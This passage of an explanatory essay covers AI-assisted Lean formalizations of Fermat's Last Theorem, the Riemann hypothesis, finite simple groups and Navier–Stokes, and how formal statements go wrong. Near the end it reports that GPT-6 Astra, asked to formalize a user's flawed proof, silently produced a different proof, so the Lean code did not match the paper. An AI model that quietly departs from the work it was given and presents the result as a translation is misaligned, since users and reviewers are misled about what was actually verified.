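The platform now listed the theorem as proved, but it had checked each step only against the statements of the steps below it, so two theorems that each assumed the other would both have passed. The team therefore recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform and then built the whole tree as one Lean project, with a test that would fail if the proof contained a `sorry` or used a nonstandard axiom. The `comparator` tool confirmed the theorem's statement, and nanoda, a second kernel, accepted every declaration. The second kernel was useful because the project started on Lean 4.30, which still had the fault behind the false Collatz disproof, and only later moved to 4.33, which fixed it.

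The chance of an unfaithful statement, W in the error bound, is close to zero here, because the statement mentions only whole numbers and the build also derives Mathlib's own version from it. Nobody has refereed the proof's definitions of modular curves, Hecke algebras and many other objects. But if the kernel accepts the whole proof, the final statement about whole numbers follows even if some of those definitions are wrong.

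The agents proved the intermediate theorems of Mazur, Ribet and others only in the special cases that the argument needs, and the project's documentation warns against citing any of them as a formalization of the general theorem. The 13 million lines therefore formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, but not the general versions of these intermediate theorems.

The proof's size made it hard to check. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the code, he tried to compile it in a sandbox on his own machine and quickly ran out of memory. He writes on the Xena Project blog that he told the company he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled there. A clean build takes nearly six hours on a machine of that size. If all the cores are busy throughout, that is about 560 hours of work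 for a single core, or three days for an eight-core laptop with enough memory.

A proof of this size is also hard to maintain. Moving it from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 changed about a quarter of the proof files, and 5,672 of them needed individual repair. About 40 percent of the theorem statements exactly duplicate a statement in another file, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Buzzard was nonetheless impressed that the proof has many layers, with later parts relying on theory the agents had developed earlier. He thinks this shows that machine-written formalizations are now solid enough to build on.

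### How the price fell

Coverage stayed low for decades because formalization took so much skilled labor. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* quotes a 2005 estimate by Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook takes about one work-week. At that rate, one person would need ten years to formalize a 500-page textbook, and the work would only verify results that nobody doubted. Research papers take even more work because they rely on background that hasn't been formalized, and the Kepler conjecture was near the upper limit of what people attempted.

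The change came quickly. Math Inc (2026) reports that in September 2025 its autoformalization system, Gauss, produced 25,000 lines for a strong form of the prime number theorem, which estimates how many primes lie below a given number. By February 2026, the company says, Gauss had reached about 200,000 lines, for Maryna Viazovska's theorems on the densest packing of spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* (2026) credits mathematicians and AI tools together for that project. In May, according to Lean's timeline, Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaProof Nexus system had autonomously proved nine problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

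Newer results have also been formalized. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that among n points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart is at most n^(1 + C/log log n) for some fixed C. Levent Alpöge found a one-page disproof, and *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* formalizes it completely in Lean, using only Lean's three standard axioms.

| Result | Lines | Time | Who did the work |
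|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture | 500,000 | About 20 work-years | Hales's team |
| Sphere packing in 8 and 24 dimensions (February 2026) | 200,000 | About three weeks with Gauss | Mathematicians and Gauss |
| Fermat's Last Theorem (August 2026) | 13 million | 11 days | Dozens of Claude agents, with occasional human direction |
| Riemann hypothesis (November 2026) | 17 million | Months, including the search for a proof | Alpöge and Claude |
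| Riemann hypothesis, shortened (November 2026) | 76,000 | A few days | Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude |

The table's time column is a better guide to the gain than lines written per day, which exaggerate it. The Kepler team wrote about 100 lines per working day, and the Claude agents wrote more than a million. But about 2.5 million of the lines in the Fermat proof are generated boilerplate, and about a fifth of all lines in the proof files are copied verbatim from elsewhere in the project.

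The Fermat run was also expensive. It used about six billion output tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), or about 460 per line of Lean in the final proof. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, that output would cost $150,000, not including the text the agents read. Smaller theorems cost much less. In another experiment, agents running on three personal Claude subscriptions took three days to formalize Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes.

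Human attention is now the scarce resource. In mid-2026, Mathlib had more than 2,600 contributions waiting, over 40 for each of its 60 reviewers, and its contributors must understand everything an AI system wrote for them. The Fermat files would fail most of Mathlib's mechanical entry rules, such as limits on file length. Claude itself judged that the new theory could enter Mathlib only if people rewrote it, using the machine-written files as a reference. So a theorem can have an accepted proof for years before Mathlib contains the theory behind it.

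### The Riemann hypothesis, checked before anyone understood it

The Fermat formalization confirmed a result that number theorists had accepted for 30 years. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard said that it shows what formalization can now do but adds nothing to our knowledge of mathematics. By contrast, Lean accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis before any person had understood it.

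The Riemann Hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which control how the primes are distributed. An earlier attempt by Claude failed to prove it but raised the share of zeros proven to satisfy it from 41.6 to 67.2 percent, Anthropic reported. On November 20, 2026, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis and of its generalization to a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. He published only the Lean code. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

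Volunteers started checking the proof the same day. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled without errors at MIT and that the proof used only the three standard axioms. Several kernels accepted the proof. Rubinstein (2026) reports the same result in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, from a separate build at the University of Waterloo. Dozens of others compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof.

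On November 21, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result, with the endorsement of the organization that develops Lean. It applies Buzzard's four questions. The formal statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. It says that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor a "trivial" zero (−2, −4, −6 and so on), then the real part of s is 1/2. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proves exactly this. The kernels that accepted the proof included the two verified ones, con-leche and con-ron.

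On the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page, human-written draft proof of the generalized hypothesis. One expert, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months. Torres recounts that several readers, with help from AI models, reported problems in it within about eight hours. Any verdict on the draft would be less firm than the one on Alpöge's code, even though the code was much longer.

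Sharing compiled proofs partly gets around the problem of size. Most of the computing time goes into compiling, when Lean reruns the tactics that construct the proof. Once somebody has compiled a proof and exported the result, others can skip this step. The exported Riemann proof fills 62 gigabytes. Con-leche checked it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads, and nanoda took 28 minutes on 80. Nobody has to trust the person who made the export, because `comparator` can test it directly.

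Some checkers still had problems, though none that counted against the proof. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean could not check it because they did not support one of its type definitions, so Sutherland used a newer con-leche instead. Five files exceeded lean4lean's default limit on computation steps but passed when he raised the limit.

Five days after the release, Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a rewritten proof, again produced with Claude. Volunteers had already tried deleting unused code from the original, but this removed at most 8 percent of it, and the trimmed version never compiled. The rewrite's compact edition has about 76,000 lines, over 99 percent fewer than the original. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented server. The compact edition takes one to two hours on an ordinary 12-core machine with 24 gigabytes of memory, according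 to Jay (2026) in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Rubinstein ran the compact edition through six kernels, and all of them accepted it. Since so much of a machine-written proof can be padding, Fermat's Last Theorem probably doesn't require 13 million lines either.

### Is trusting Lean an appeal to authority?

A week before the Riemann proof, Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow at the Université du Québec à Montréal, published an objection to accepting results this way. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he grants that he believes claims Lean has verified, but says this is basically an appeal to authority. He defends a standard from Descartes, by which he doesn't *know* a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself.

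Friedman starts from the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes's account of deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic who gives way only when compelled. Lean mechanizes the skeptic, but a human skeptic also gains understanding from the exchange. Friedman takes an example from the mathematician David Bessis, that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points. Anyone who doubts this can try to picture a line that meets the circle three times, and by failing they see why it can't happen. Someone who reads only that a computer has accepted the claim misses that experience.

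One reply is that anyone can recheck a formal proof, so nobody has to accept it on authority. An earlier essay, *Formal proof and trust*, bases trust in a checker on reproducibility. It describes a hypothetical skeptic 50 years from now who rebuilds a proof checker on new technology and runs the old proofs through it. Buzzard showed similar skepticism when he refused to vouch for the Fermat proof until he had compiled it. Readers also have to take less on trust than it seems. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) recommends that a person check the short, readable part of an argument and a machine check the long part. For Fermat's Last Theorem, the readable part is a line of school algebra.

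This reply partly answers the charge of authority. Most people will never run a kernel, let alone audit one, so they rely on those who do. They also rely on experts for Wiles's original proof, but checking that proof takes years of training, while checking the Lean version takes a rented server. The reply doesn't address Friedman's other complaint, since someone could rerun every check on the Riemann proof and still have no idea why the hypothesis is true.

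Mathematicians noticed that gap at once. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people had digested them. A readable proof about the equations of fluid flow came first and the Riemann proof last. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist whom Torres cites, expected the Riemann proof to stand but thought distilling its ideas would take years.

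*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components and locates nearly all the difficulty in one estimate, an upper bound on certain sums over primes. Lean separately checked that the hypothesis follows if this estimate is assumed. Readers of the Lean code can therefore start with that deduction, which is the easier part, without first understanding the proof of the estimate.

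The estimate itself is much less accessible. With the help of three AI systems, Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide in the style of classical number theory. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from the estimate, and the estimate from 13 other hypotheses. Lean has accepted a complete proof, but in the guide's second version, from November 22, none of the 13 had a full proof written for people.

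## Finite simple groups and the Hodge conjecture: when the statement itself needs checking

Buzzard's misstatement of Fermat's Last Theorem compiles but forgets to exclude zeros. Here it is in different letters, with a third line that proves it false:

```lean
def FermatMisstated : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z k : ℕ, 3 ≤ k → x^k + y^k ≠ z^k
example : ¬ FermatMisstated := fun h => h 0 0 0 3 (by norm_num) (by norm_num)
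```

Here `h` is the assumption that the statement holds. Applied to the numbers 0, 0, 0 and 3, it gives 0³ + 0³ ≠ 0³, which contradicts simple arithmetic. The repair has to exclude more than this one case, since 5³ + 0³ = 5³ is a counterexample too. Both x and y must be positive:

```lean
def FermatRepaired : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z k : ℕ, 0 < x → 0 < y → 3 ≤ k → x^k + y^k ≠ z^k
```

No condition on z is necessary, because the left side is now positive and z therefore can't be 0.

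Buzzard's version does little harm, since nobody can prove it and anyone who knows Lean will see what is missing. A misstatement is more dangerous when it has a proof, because readers will then think Lean has checked a proof of the famous theorem. A misstatement is also much harder to spot when it depends on thousands of lines of definitions.

### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is a collection of symmetries that can be combined and undone, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite groups break down into simple groups, roughly as whole numbers break down into primes. The classification theorem lists all the finite simple groups: the cyclic groups of prime order, the alternating groups on at least five symbols, 16 infinite families of groups of Lie type, and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The largest sporadic group, the Monster, has about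 8 × 10⁵³ elements. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which is roughly 15,000 pages long.

Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a complete Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups on October 26. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's engineers and mathematicians, produced 43.1 million lines in 24 days. They found 34 noteworthy problems in the published record. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where the Lean proof takes a different route, according to the project's website, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues.

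The formal statement is in Tau Ceti, a library that AI systems write and review, following people's plans. As Buzzard explains on the Xena Project blog, the file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines of Tau Ceti code in 900 files. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means, including those of the sporadic groups, most of which Mathlib lacks. In November Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. The library's documentation calls AI-formalized definitions "a priori, untrustworthy".

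Because the kernel checks the 43.1 million lines of proof, people have to read only 5,600 lines, but those lines are difficult. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019), an earlier Lean statement of the theorem, defines most of the sporadic groups by presentations, which list generators and the equations they satisfy. One wrong exponent in a presentation can define a different group, perhaps one with a single element, and the file may still compile.

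The kernel can't catch this because it treats a name only as a label. If someone replaced the Monster's name with "Group17" throughout the project, every check would come out the same. Nothing the kernel receives connects the label to the group that Robert Griess constructed in 1980. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (Avigad, Ganor and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler example. A proof that `mul x y = mul y x` shows that multiplication is commutative only if `mul` is multiplication. If `mul` were mistakenly defined as addition, the theorem would still be true and the kernel would still accept the proof.

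### A conjecture that takes 10,000 lines to state

The Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, concerns shapes defined by polynomial equations over the complex numbers. Each shape has cohomology classes, which are algebraic objects that record its holes. Some of these classes come from smaller shapes inside it that are also defined by polynomial equations. The conjecture is that every class satisfying a particular analytic condition is a combination, with rational coefficients, of classes that come from these smaller shapes.

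In 2019 Buzzard asked on the Lean community's chat server, in a thread called *The Hodge Conjecture*, how far Lean was from being able to state the conjecture. Sébastien Gouëzel replied "Quite far", since Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, had no cohomology yet. By November 2026 somebody had written a formal statement and proposed it for Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's public collection of mathematical statements in Lean. The statement needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, partly because Mathlib doesn't have the cycle class map, which takes each smaller shape to its cohomology class.

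A small mistake in formalizing the Hodge conjecture can produce a false statement. Michael Atiyah and Friedrich Hirzebruch showed that the conjecture is false with integer coefficients in place of rational ones, a result discussed in the Clay Mathematics Institute's official problem description (2022). If a formal statement used integer coefficients by mistake, an AI system might disprove it and appear to have settled a million-dollar problem.

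### How statements go wrong

Contributors to Formal Conjectures record the mistakes they fix, which makes the collection a good source of real examples. The paper *Formal Conjectures* (2026) counts 7,559 statements, of which 1,642 are open research problems, and sorts 291 corrected mistakes by cause. In 140 cases the formalizer had misrepresented the source, for example by leaving out a condition. Another 103 came from overlooking how Lean represents types or operations. In 39 the source itself was incomplete or wrong, and the remaining nine were slips of syntax, such as a misplaced parenthesis.

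Some statements are true only because their hypotheses can never hold. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, found one in CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems. An early version of a problem about a periodic sequence expressed "N is the shortest period" by requiring that no number below N be a period. But 0 counts as a period, because shifting a sequence by zero places leaves it unchanged. No positive N can therefore meet the requirement, so any conclusion can be proved from it.

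Boundary cases cause similar errors. A group has polynomial growth if, for some constants C and d, the number of elements reachable by multiplying at most n generators never exceeds C·nᵈ. A definition in Formal Conjectures required this for every natural number n, including 0. When n is 0, the identity is the only reachable element, so the count is 1, but C·0ᵈ is 0 unless d is 0. So d had to be 0, which bounded the count by a constant. Only finite groups satisfied the definition, which therefore excluded the integers, a standard example of polynomial growth. The corrected definition requires the bound only for n > 0.

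Moving a quantifier can change the question. Erdős problem 944 asks whether, for every k ≥ 4 and r ≥ 1, some graph needs exactly k colors and meets further conditions that involve r. The first formal version fixed the graph's set of vertices before k, so the same set had to work for every k. No finite set can, because a graph never needs more colors than it has vertices.

Default values are a hazard peculiar to formal languages. A Lean function must return a value for every input of the right type, so Mathlib assigns the value 0 to 2/0, to the real square root of −1, and to 2 − 3 in the natural numbers. This produces no contradiction, because a rule such as (a/b)·b = a requires b to be nonzero, but it can change what a statement means without causing an error message. *ProofVMM* (2026), an audit of work on the Prove2Me platform, includes among its examples the infimum of the empty set, which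 Lean takes to be 0. With that convention, "the smallest n with this property is at most 10" is true when no n has the property. Formal Conjectures had a definition that required every coefficient of a polynomial to be odd. Lean's coefficient function returns 0, an even number, for all powers above the polynomial's degree, so no polynomial satisfied the definition.

A formalizer can also copy a source too literally. In one of Ben Green's open problems, A and B are sets of whole numbers between 1 and N, each with at least N^0.49 members, and the question is whether some sum of a member of A and a member of B must be composite. Green means this for large N. The Lean version covered every positive N, including N = 1, where the claim fails because both sets are {1} and the only sum is 2, a prime.

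Problems that ask for an answer have a further weakness. If the question is which numbers have property P, a solver can answer "the numbers with property P" and prove that this is correct in one step. The Formal Conjectures documentation leaves it to people to decide whether an answer is mathematically meaningful.

### How often it happens

The most careful measurement comes from *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, by Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Buzzard. They spent ten months writing Lean statements by hand for the main results of 50 papers published since 2020 in the Annals, one of the most selective journals in mathematics. They reviewed each statement in depth and then ran three audits with AI models, two with Claude Fable 5 and one with GPT 5.6 Sol. The audits found mistakes in 11 of the 50 Lean statements. In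 seven other cases, the Lean statement matched the paper, but the published theorem was false because it lacked an assumption.

Nearly all of these gaps in the papers were trivial. For example, one theorem bounds a positive number above by an expression containing the logarithm of a certain size. When that size is 1, the logarithm is 0, and the theorem would require the positive number to be below zero. The authors clearly meant to exclude this case.

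The 50 statements were also among the easiest to write. The team rated all 207 papers from the period by how hard their main theorems would be to state, and 36 of the 50 were in the easiest class, for which Mathlib already has every definition. Thirty of the 207 need definitions that would be major research projects in themselves, and the team has not attempted any of those papers.

The other figures come from collections with looser controls. *Formal Conjectures* reports an audit of 100 statements drawn at random from those not marked as open. The audit found 14 unfaithful statements and may have missed others. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers on 13 versions of five benchmarks that AI developers use to test their provers. The checkers search for counterexamples, contradictory hypotheses and unguarded divisions, and they confirmed 398 defects with machine-checked certificates.

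| Sample | How the mistakes came to light | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 *Annals* theorems, written and reviewed by experts (Browning and colleagues) | AI audits, with each finding reviewed by the team | 11 wrong statements, plus 7 gaps in the papers |
| 100 statements from *Formal Conjectures* | Community fixes, manual checks and language models | At least 14 unfaithful statements |
| About 10,000 benchmark problems, many of them duplicates (Ammanamanchi and colleagues) | Automatic checkers | 398 certified defects |
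| 3,604 statements in Formal Conjectures by October 2, 2026 (Browning and colleagues) | Reports from contributors over time | 511 merged corrections |

The first two rows give rates of 22 and 14 percent. Both samples are small, and with sampling error alone the true rates could be anywhere from 13 to 35 percent for the first and 9 to 22 percent for the second. The last two rows don't give a rate per problem, because the benchmark versions overlap and a single statement may need several corrections. Still, a research-level statement has roughly a one in six chance of being wrong before any audit, which is thousands of times higher than any plausible chance of a kernel failure for an honest author.

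### Readers, tests and models

The *Annals* project shows the limits of the obvious remedy, expert reading. The people who missed 11 mistakes knew both Lean and the mathematics, and were looking for this kind of error. A reader who knows the intended theorem can easily see it in the code even when the code states something else.

Auditors can also be wrong. Ammanamanchi and colleagues criticize the Lean version of a textbook exercise in the benchmark ProofNet for omitting the condition that a vector space is finite-dimensional, which they call essential. The Lean version is more general than the exercise, but it is still true. The proof requires only that every subspace has a complement, and the axiom of choice, which Lean includes, guarantees this in any dimension.

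Checking a formal statement is more useful before anyone has a proof, because the prover then can't shape the statement. Formal Conjectures already contained statements of the Jacobian conjecture and of the Hopf problem (whether the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure). When AI-assisted solutions to both appeared in 2026, provers had vetted statements to work from that they had not written.

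Another remedy is to prove sanity lemmas, simple facts that should hold if a definition is right. Avigad and colleagues describe this as the usual way to gain confidence in a library. Trying to prove that the integers have polynomial growth would have exposed the faulty definition immediately, because no proof was possible. Formal Conjectures has 2,752 test and supporting lemmas of this sort, more than a third of its contents.

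The value of such lemmas depends on which ones someone chooses. Proving that an operation is commutative doesn't show that it is multiplication, because addition is commutative too. Proving the rules 0·y = 0 and (x + 1)·y = x·y + y does, because multiplication is the only operation on the natural numbers that satisfies both. A few well-chosen lemmas can therefore settle the meaning of a definition completely, even where a hundred weak ones may not.

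*A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) constructs 15 of the 26 sporadic groups in Lean and proves that each is simple and has the right number of elements. If one accepts the classification as mathematicians know it, those two facts identify each of the 15, because no other simple group has the same size. Höhn's definitions are separate from those in Tau Ceti, so one would still have to prove that the two versions of each group agree. The other 11 sporadic groups, including the Monster, are not yet in the atlas.

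Language models offer a check that takes less work. In back-translation, a model turns the Lean statement into ordinary language without seeing the original, and a person or another model compares the result with the original. This can catch a missing condition or a misplaced quantifier. It is much less likely to catch a bad definition if the model reads only the final theorem, because the model will translate a definition named `Monster` as "the Monster group" whatever it contains. The model has to translate the definitions too, down to notions already vetted in Mathlib.

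*Fyan* (2026) describes a related method, in which a model extracts the content of the source and of the Lean statement and compares them piece by piece. Its designers tested it on 835 usable pairs of informal and formal statements from two older benchmarks. It produced 39 false alarms and cost about 0.15 yuan per pair, about 20 times as much as asking a model whether the two match. The designers accept the false alarms because each one leads only to another round of repair, whereas a missed mistake spreads to everything built on it. The pairs are competition problems and undergraduate exercises, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence of how well the method works on 5,600 lines of group theory.

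Many evaluations of autoformalization check even less than this. *Sage* (2026) points out that they typically report how many statements compile, a test that Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem passes.

The *Annals* audits involved more than comparison. The prompt also included suggestions to try special cases and to look for a disproof, or for a proof much simpler than the published one, since either would indicate a mistake. Browning and colleagues know of no further errors since they released the corrected statements in August, and by October 2 outside teams had submitted accepted proofs of 40 of the 50. Tau Ceti also instructs its AI reviewers to look for misstatements and vacuous theorems. But if the writer and the reviewer are similar models, they may make the same mistake about a definition.

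### A proof as evidence for its own definitions

Buzzard thinks that by far the strongest evidence for the formal classification statement is that Axiom's code proves it. If the 5,600 lines meant to describe the Monster described some other group, the real Monster would still be a finite simple group but would match nothing on the list. The formal theorem would then be false, and a sound kernel would accept no proof of it. The same reasoning applies to any other group that the list leaves out or describes wrongly, so one accepted proof tests all 26 sporadic definitions together. Van Doorn's 2019 statement had no such support, because it replaced the missing proofs with an axiom that proves any proposition.

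This test detects only lists that are too short. In van Doorn's version, the theorem has the form "if G is finite and simple, then G is cyclic of prime order, or alternating, or …". A theorem of this form stays true when the list has extra entries. If a definition of "group of Lie type" were loose enough to include every finite group, the theorem would be trivial. Ruling out such mistakes requires proving that the groups on the list are simple and differ from one another.

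The length of Axiom's proof is some evidence that the statement isn't trivial, though agents working from a detailed plan might follow the plan even when a shortcut exists. A better test is to ask a strong AI system to look for a shortcut, as in the *Annals* prompt.

For more ordinary statements, Buzzard's argument is weaker. Of the 14 unfaithful statements in the Formal Conjectures audit, four were unprovable as written, and a successful proof would have ruled out only those. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning without becoming easier, and three were weaker than the original. If provers had solved all 96 provable statements, ten of the accepted proofs, about 10 percent, would have proved something other than the intended claim. That percentage is an estimate, for a collection of this quality, of W, the term in the error bound for the chance that a statement is unfaithful.

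Misstatements cause more trouble among open problems, because the misstated ones are often the easiest to solve. Suppose three of 100 open problems are accidentally trivial. If a prover solves those three and two real ones, three of its five accepted proofs are worthless. *Formal Conjectures* reports that the proofs and disproofs automated systems find across its collection mainly reveal misstatements, and that its maintainers inspect every result on an open problem by hand.

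Occasionally, a proof of a flawed formal statement also proves the intended one. The formal version of Erdős problem 124 contained an unintended extra hypothesis, but the AI prover Aristotle found a proof that doesn't use it. Disproofs deserve more suspicion than proofs, since a single overlooked boundary case can make the formal version of a deep conjecture false. Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is false because it allows zeros.

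The Hodge conjecture has no proof that could be used to test its definitions, but two known theorems could partly test them. Solomon Lefschetz proved the conjecture in the 1920s for the classes that come from subshapes one dimension lower than the whole, and Atiyah and Hirzebruch refuted the version with integer coefficients. If the 10,000 lines are right, both results should be provable from them in Lean. Neither proof would test every definition, but if either result turned out to be false under these definitions, the statement would be wrong.

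## The Navier–Stokes proof: a checked theorem beside an unchecked paper

New mathematical results increasingly come with both a paper and a Lean proof of the main theorem. Even when the formal statement matches the paper's theorem, the Lean proof can be correct while the paper contains a mistake, because Lean's kernel checks only the formal proof. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations has become the main example.

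The equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid of constant density with velocity u, pressure p and viscosity ν, under an external force f, they are

$$\partial_t u + (u\cdot\nabla)u - \nu\Delta u + \nabla p = f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0.$$

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether smooth fluid motion in three dimensions always stays smooth or can "blow up", with speeds growing without bound in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on September 8, announced a proof that it can blow up. About 10,000 AI agents working together found the argument in 88 hours, and the company's GPT-6 Astra model took another 17 hours to formalize and verify the result in Lean.

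OpenAI's 165-page paper *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* constructs a vortex that spins faster as its core shrinks. Anyone can choose a flow and then define the force to make the equation balance, so the difficulty is keeping that force smooth while the velocity becomes infinite. With τ as the time left before the blow-up, the core's radius shrinks like τ^(1/2) and its height like τ^(1/2 − h), for a small fixed number h, while its speed grows like τ^(−1/2 − h). The core's energy is roughly its volume times the square of its speed, or τ^(1/2 − 3h), which goes to zero. Small waves around the core cancel the part of the force that would otherwise become infinite.

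The official problem description offers four alternatives. In A and B, solutions always stay smooth without an external force, in unbounded space and in a periodic setting respectively. In C and D, solutions can break down in those two settings, and a smooth force is allowed. OpenAI proved C and D. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts had been thinking about the version without a force, which is still open. Luis Silvestre, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, told Howlett that the Clay problem is settled but the main problem is not. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) describes the problem as "apparently" settled and the prize process as "deliberately unhurried". OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

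The Lean code is in OpenAI's public repository *NavierStokesAndEuler*. It contains proofs of C and D, a proof of a related result about fluids without viscosity or external force, and instructions for rechecking everything with `comparator`. Alternatives C and D involve only smooth functions, derivatives, integrals and similar concepts, so their formal versions are much easier to vet than a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture.

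### A wrong proof becomes a right one

On October 6, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argued in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* that the Lean code does not guarantee that OpenAI's paper is correct. They introduce the problem with a theorem from school algebra, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra this "proof": the polynomial equals (x − 1)(x + 1)², and both factors are nonnegative for these x.

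Both claims are false. At x = 0 the polynomial is 1 but the product is −1, and x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1. The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). Asked to write the user's argument in Lean, the model found the correct factorization and returned a valid proof. Such a proof can be very short:

```lean
example (x : ℝ) (h : -1 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have e : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
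  rw [e]; exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
```

The tactic `ring` proves identities by expanding both sides, so it would fail if the second line contained the user's factorization. That failure would have exposed the mistake, but the translation was unfaithful, and Lean accepts the resulting file.

In another of their examples, the written proof is correct but the model replaces it. The theorem is that the trace of A², the sum of its diagonal entries, is never negative when A is a symmetric matrix of real numbers. The written proof first changes coordinates to make A diagonal. The model's Lean proof skips this step and uses the fact that the trace of A² is the sum of the squares of all the entries of A.

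Such substitutions are a natural result of how AI systems formalize proofs. The system drafts a Lean proof using the written one as a guide, then revises it until Lean accepts it. No step compares the accepted proof with the written one. If the written proof is wrong, the system can succeed only by departing from it.

### Four derivatives or five

Lemma 8.6 of OpenAI's paper is about solving an equation Nφ = F. Here F is a smooth periodic function of two variables with average zero, and N differentiates in the fixed direction v = (√2 − 1, 1). The solution, written N⁻¹F, must not be wildly larger than F. Let ‖F‖ with subscript Cʳ stand for the largest size reached by F or any of its derivatives up to order r. The paper's estimate and the closest one that Bastounis and colleagues found in the Lean code are, for every m ≥ 0,

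$$\text{paper: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le C_m\,\|F\|_{C^{m+4}}, \qquad \text{Lean: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le K_m\,\|F\|_{C^{m+5}},$$

where the constants do not depend on F. To control m derivatives of the solution, the paper needs m + 4 derivatives of F and the Lean version needs m + 5.

The Lean estimate is weaker because it requires control of m + 5 derivatives, while the paper's requires only m + 4. Adding a derivative to the list can't lower the maximum, so a bound in terms of m + 4 derivatives implies one in terms of m + 5, but not the other way round. The gap is large for functions that oscillate quickly. For example, each derivative of sin(2π·1000·y) multiplies its size by about 6,300, so the Lean bound for that function is about 6,300 times looser than the paper's, ignoring the constants.

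The extra derivative comes from how the two proofs add up an infinite series. F can be written as a sum of waves, each labeled by a pair of whole numbers k = (k₁, k₂), with higher frequencies for larger k. N multiplies wave k by 2πi(v·k), so solving the equation means dividing by that number, which works only if v·k isn't too close to zero. Multiplying v·k = √2k₁ + (k₂ − k₁) by √2k₁ − (k₂ − k₁) gives 2k₁² − (k₂ − k₁)², a whole number that isn't zero because √2 is irrational. So v·k is at least some constant divided by |k|, and dividing by it enlarges a wave by at most a constant times |k|.

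The rest is a count of powers of |k|. Bounds on m + 4 derivatives of F make the coefficient of wave k no larger than a constant times |k|^−(m+4). Differentiating the solution m times multiplies this by |k|^m, and the division contributes one more factor of |k|, which leaves |k|⁻³. The number of pairs k of size about r grows in proportion to r, so the total behaves like the sum of r · r⁻³ = 1/r², which is finite. The Lean proof instead uses a general-purpose lemma that leaves |k|⁻⁴, which requires a bound on one more derivative.

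The paper's estimate is therefore correct, although Lean has not checked it in that form. The difference does not affect the theorem, because F has derivatives of every order and the paper uses the lemma only to show that each inversion loses a fixed number of derivatives. The accepted Lean proof reaches the same conclusion with a loss of five derivatives instead of four.

The other discrepancy is more substantial. Near the end of the paper, OpenAI shows that two solutions with the same force must be identical. One step bounds the effect of the pressure difference near the edge of a ball of radius R. The paper's bound depends only on the local size of the velocity difference, while the Lean bound also involves its gradient, and neither bound follows readily from the other. The written proof cites a published theorem about operators called Riesz transforms. The Lean proof instead uses a special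 case that is much easier to prove. A formal proof can't rely on a cited theorem unless someone has formalized it, which may be why the model used the special case.

Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about both passages and then compared the paper and the code themselves. They told the model that they suspected a mistranslation, so its agreement is weak evidence by itself. But the formulas differ, as anyone can confirm by reading them side by side. The researchers call this checking delicate and very time-consuming, and they expect more discrepancies to turn up.

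### What Lean has answered

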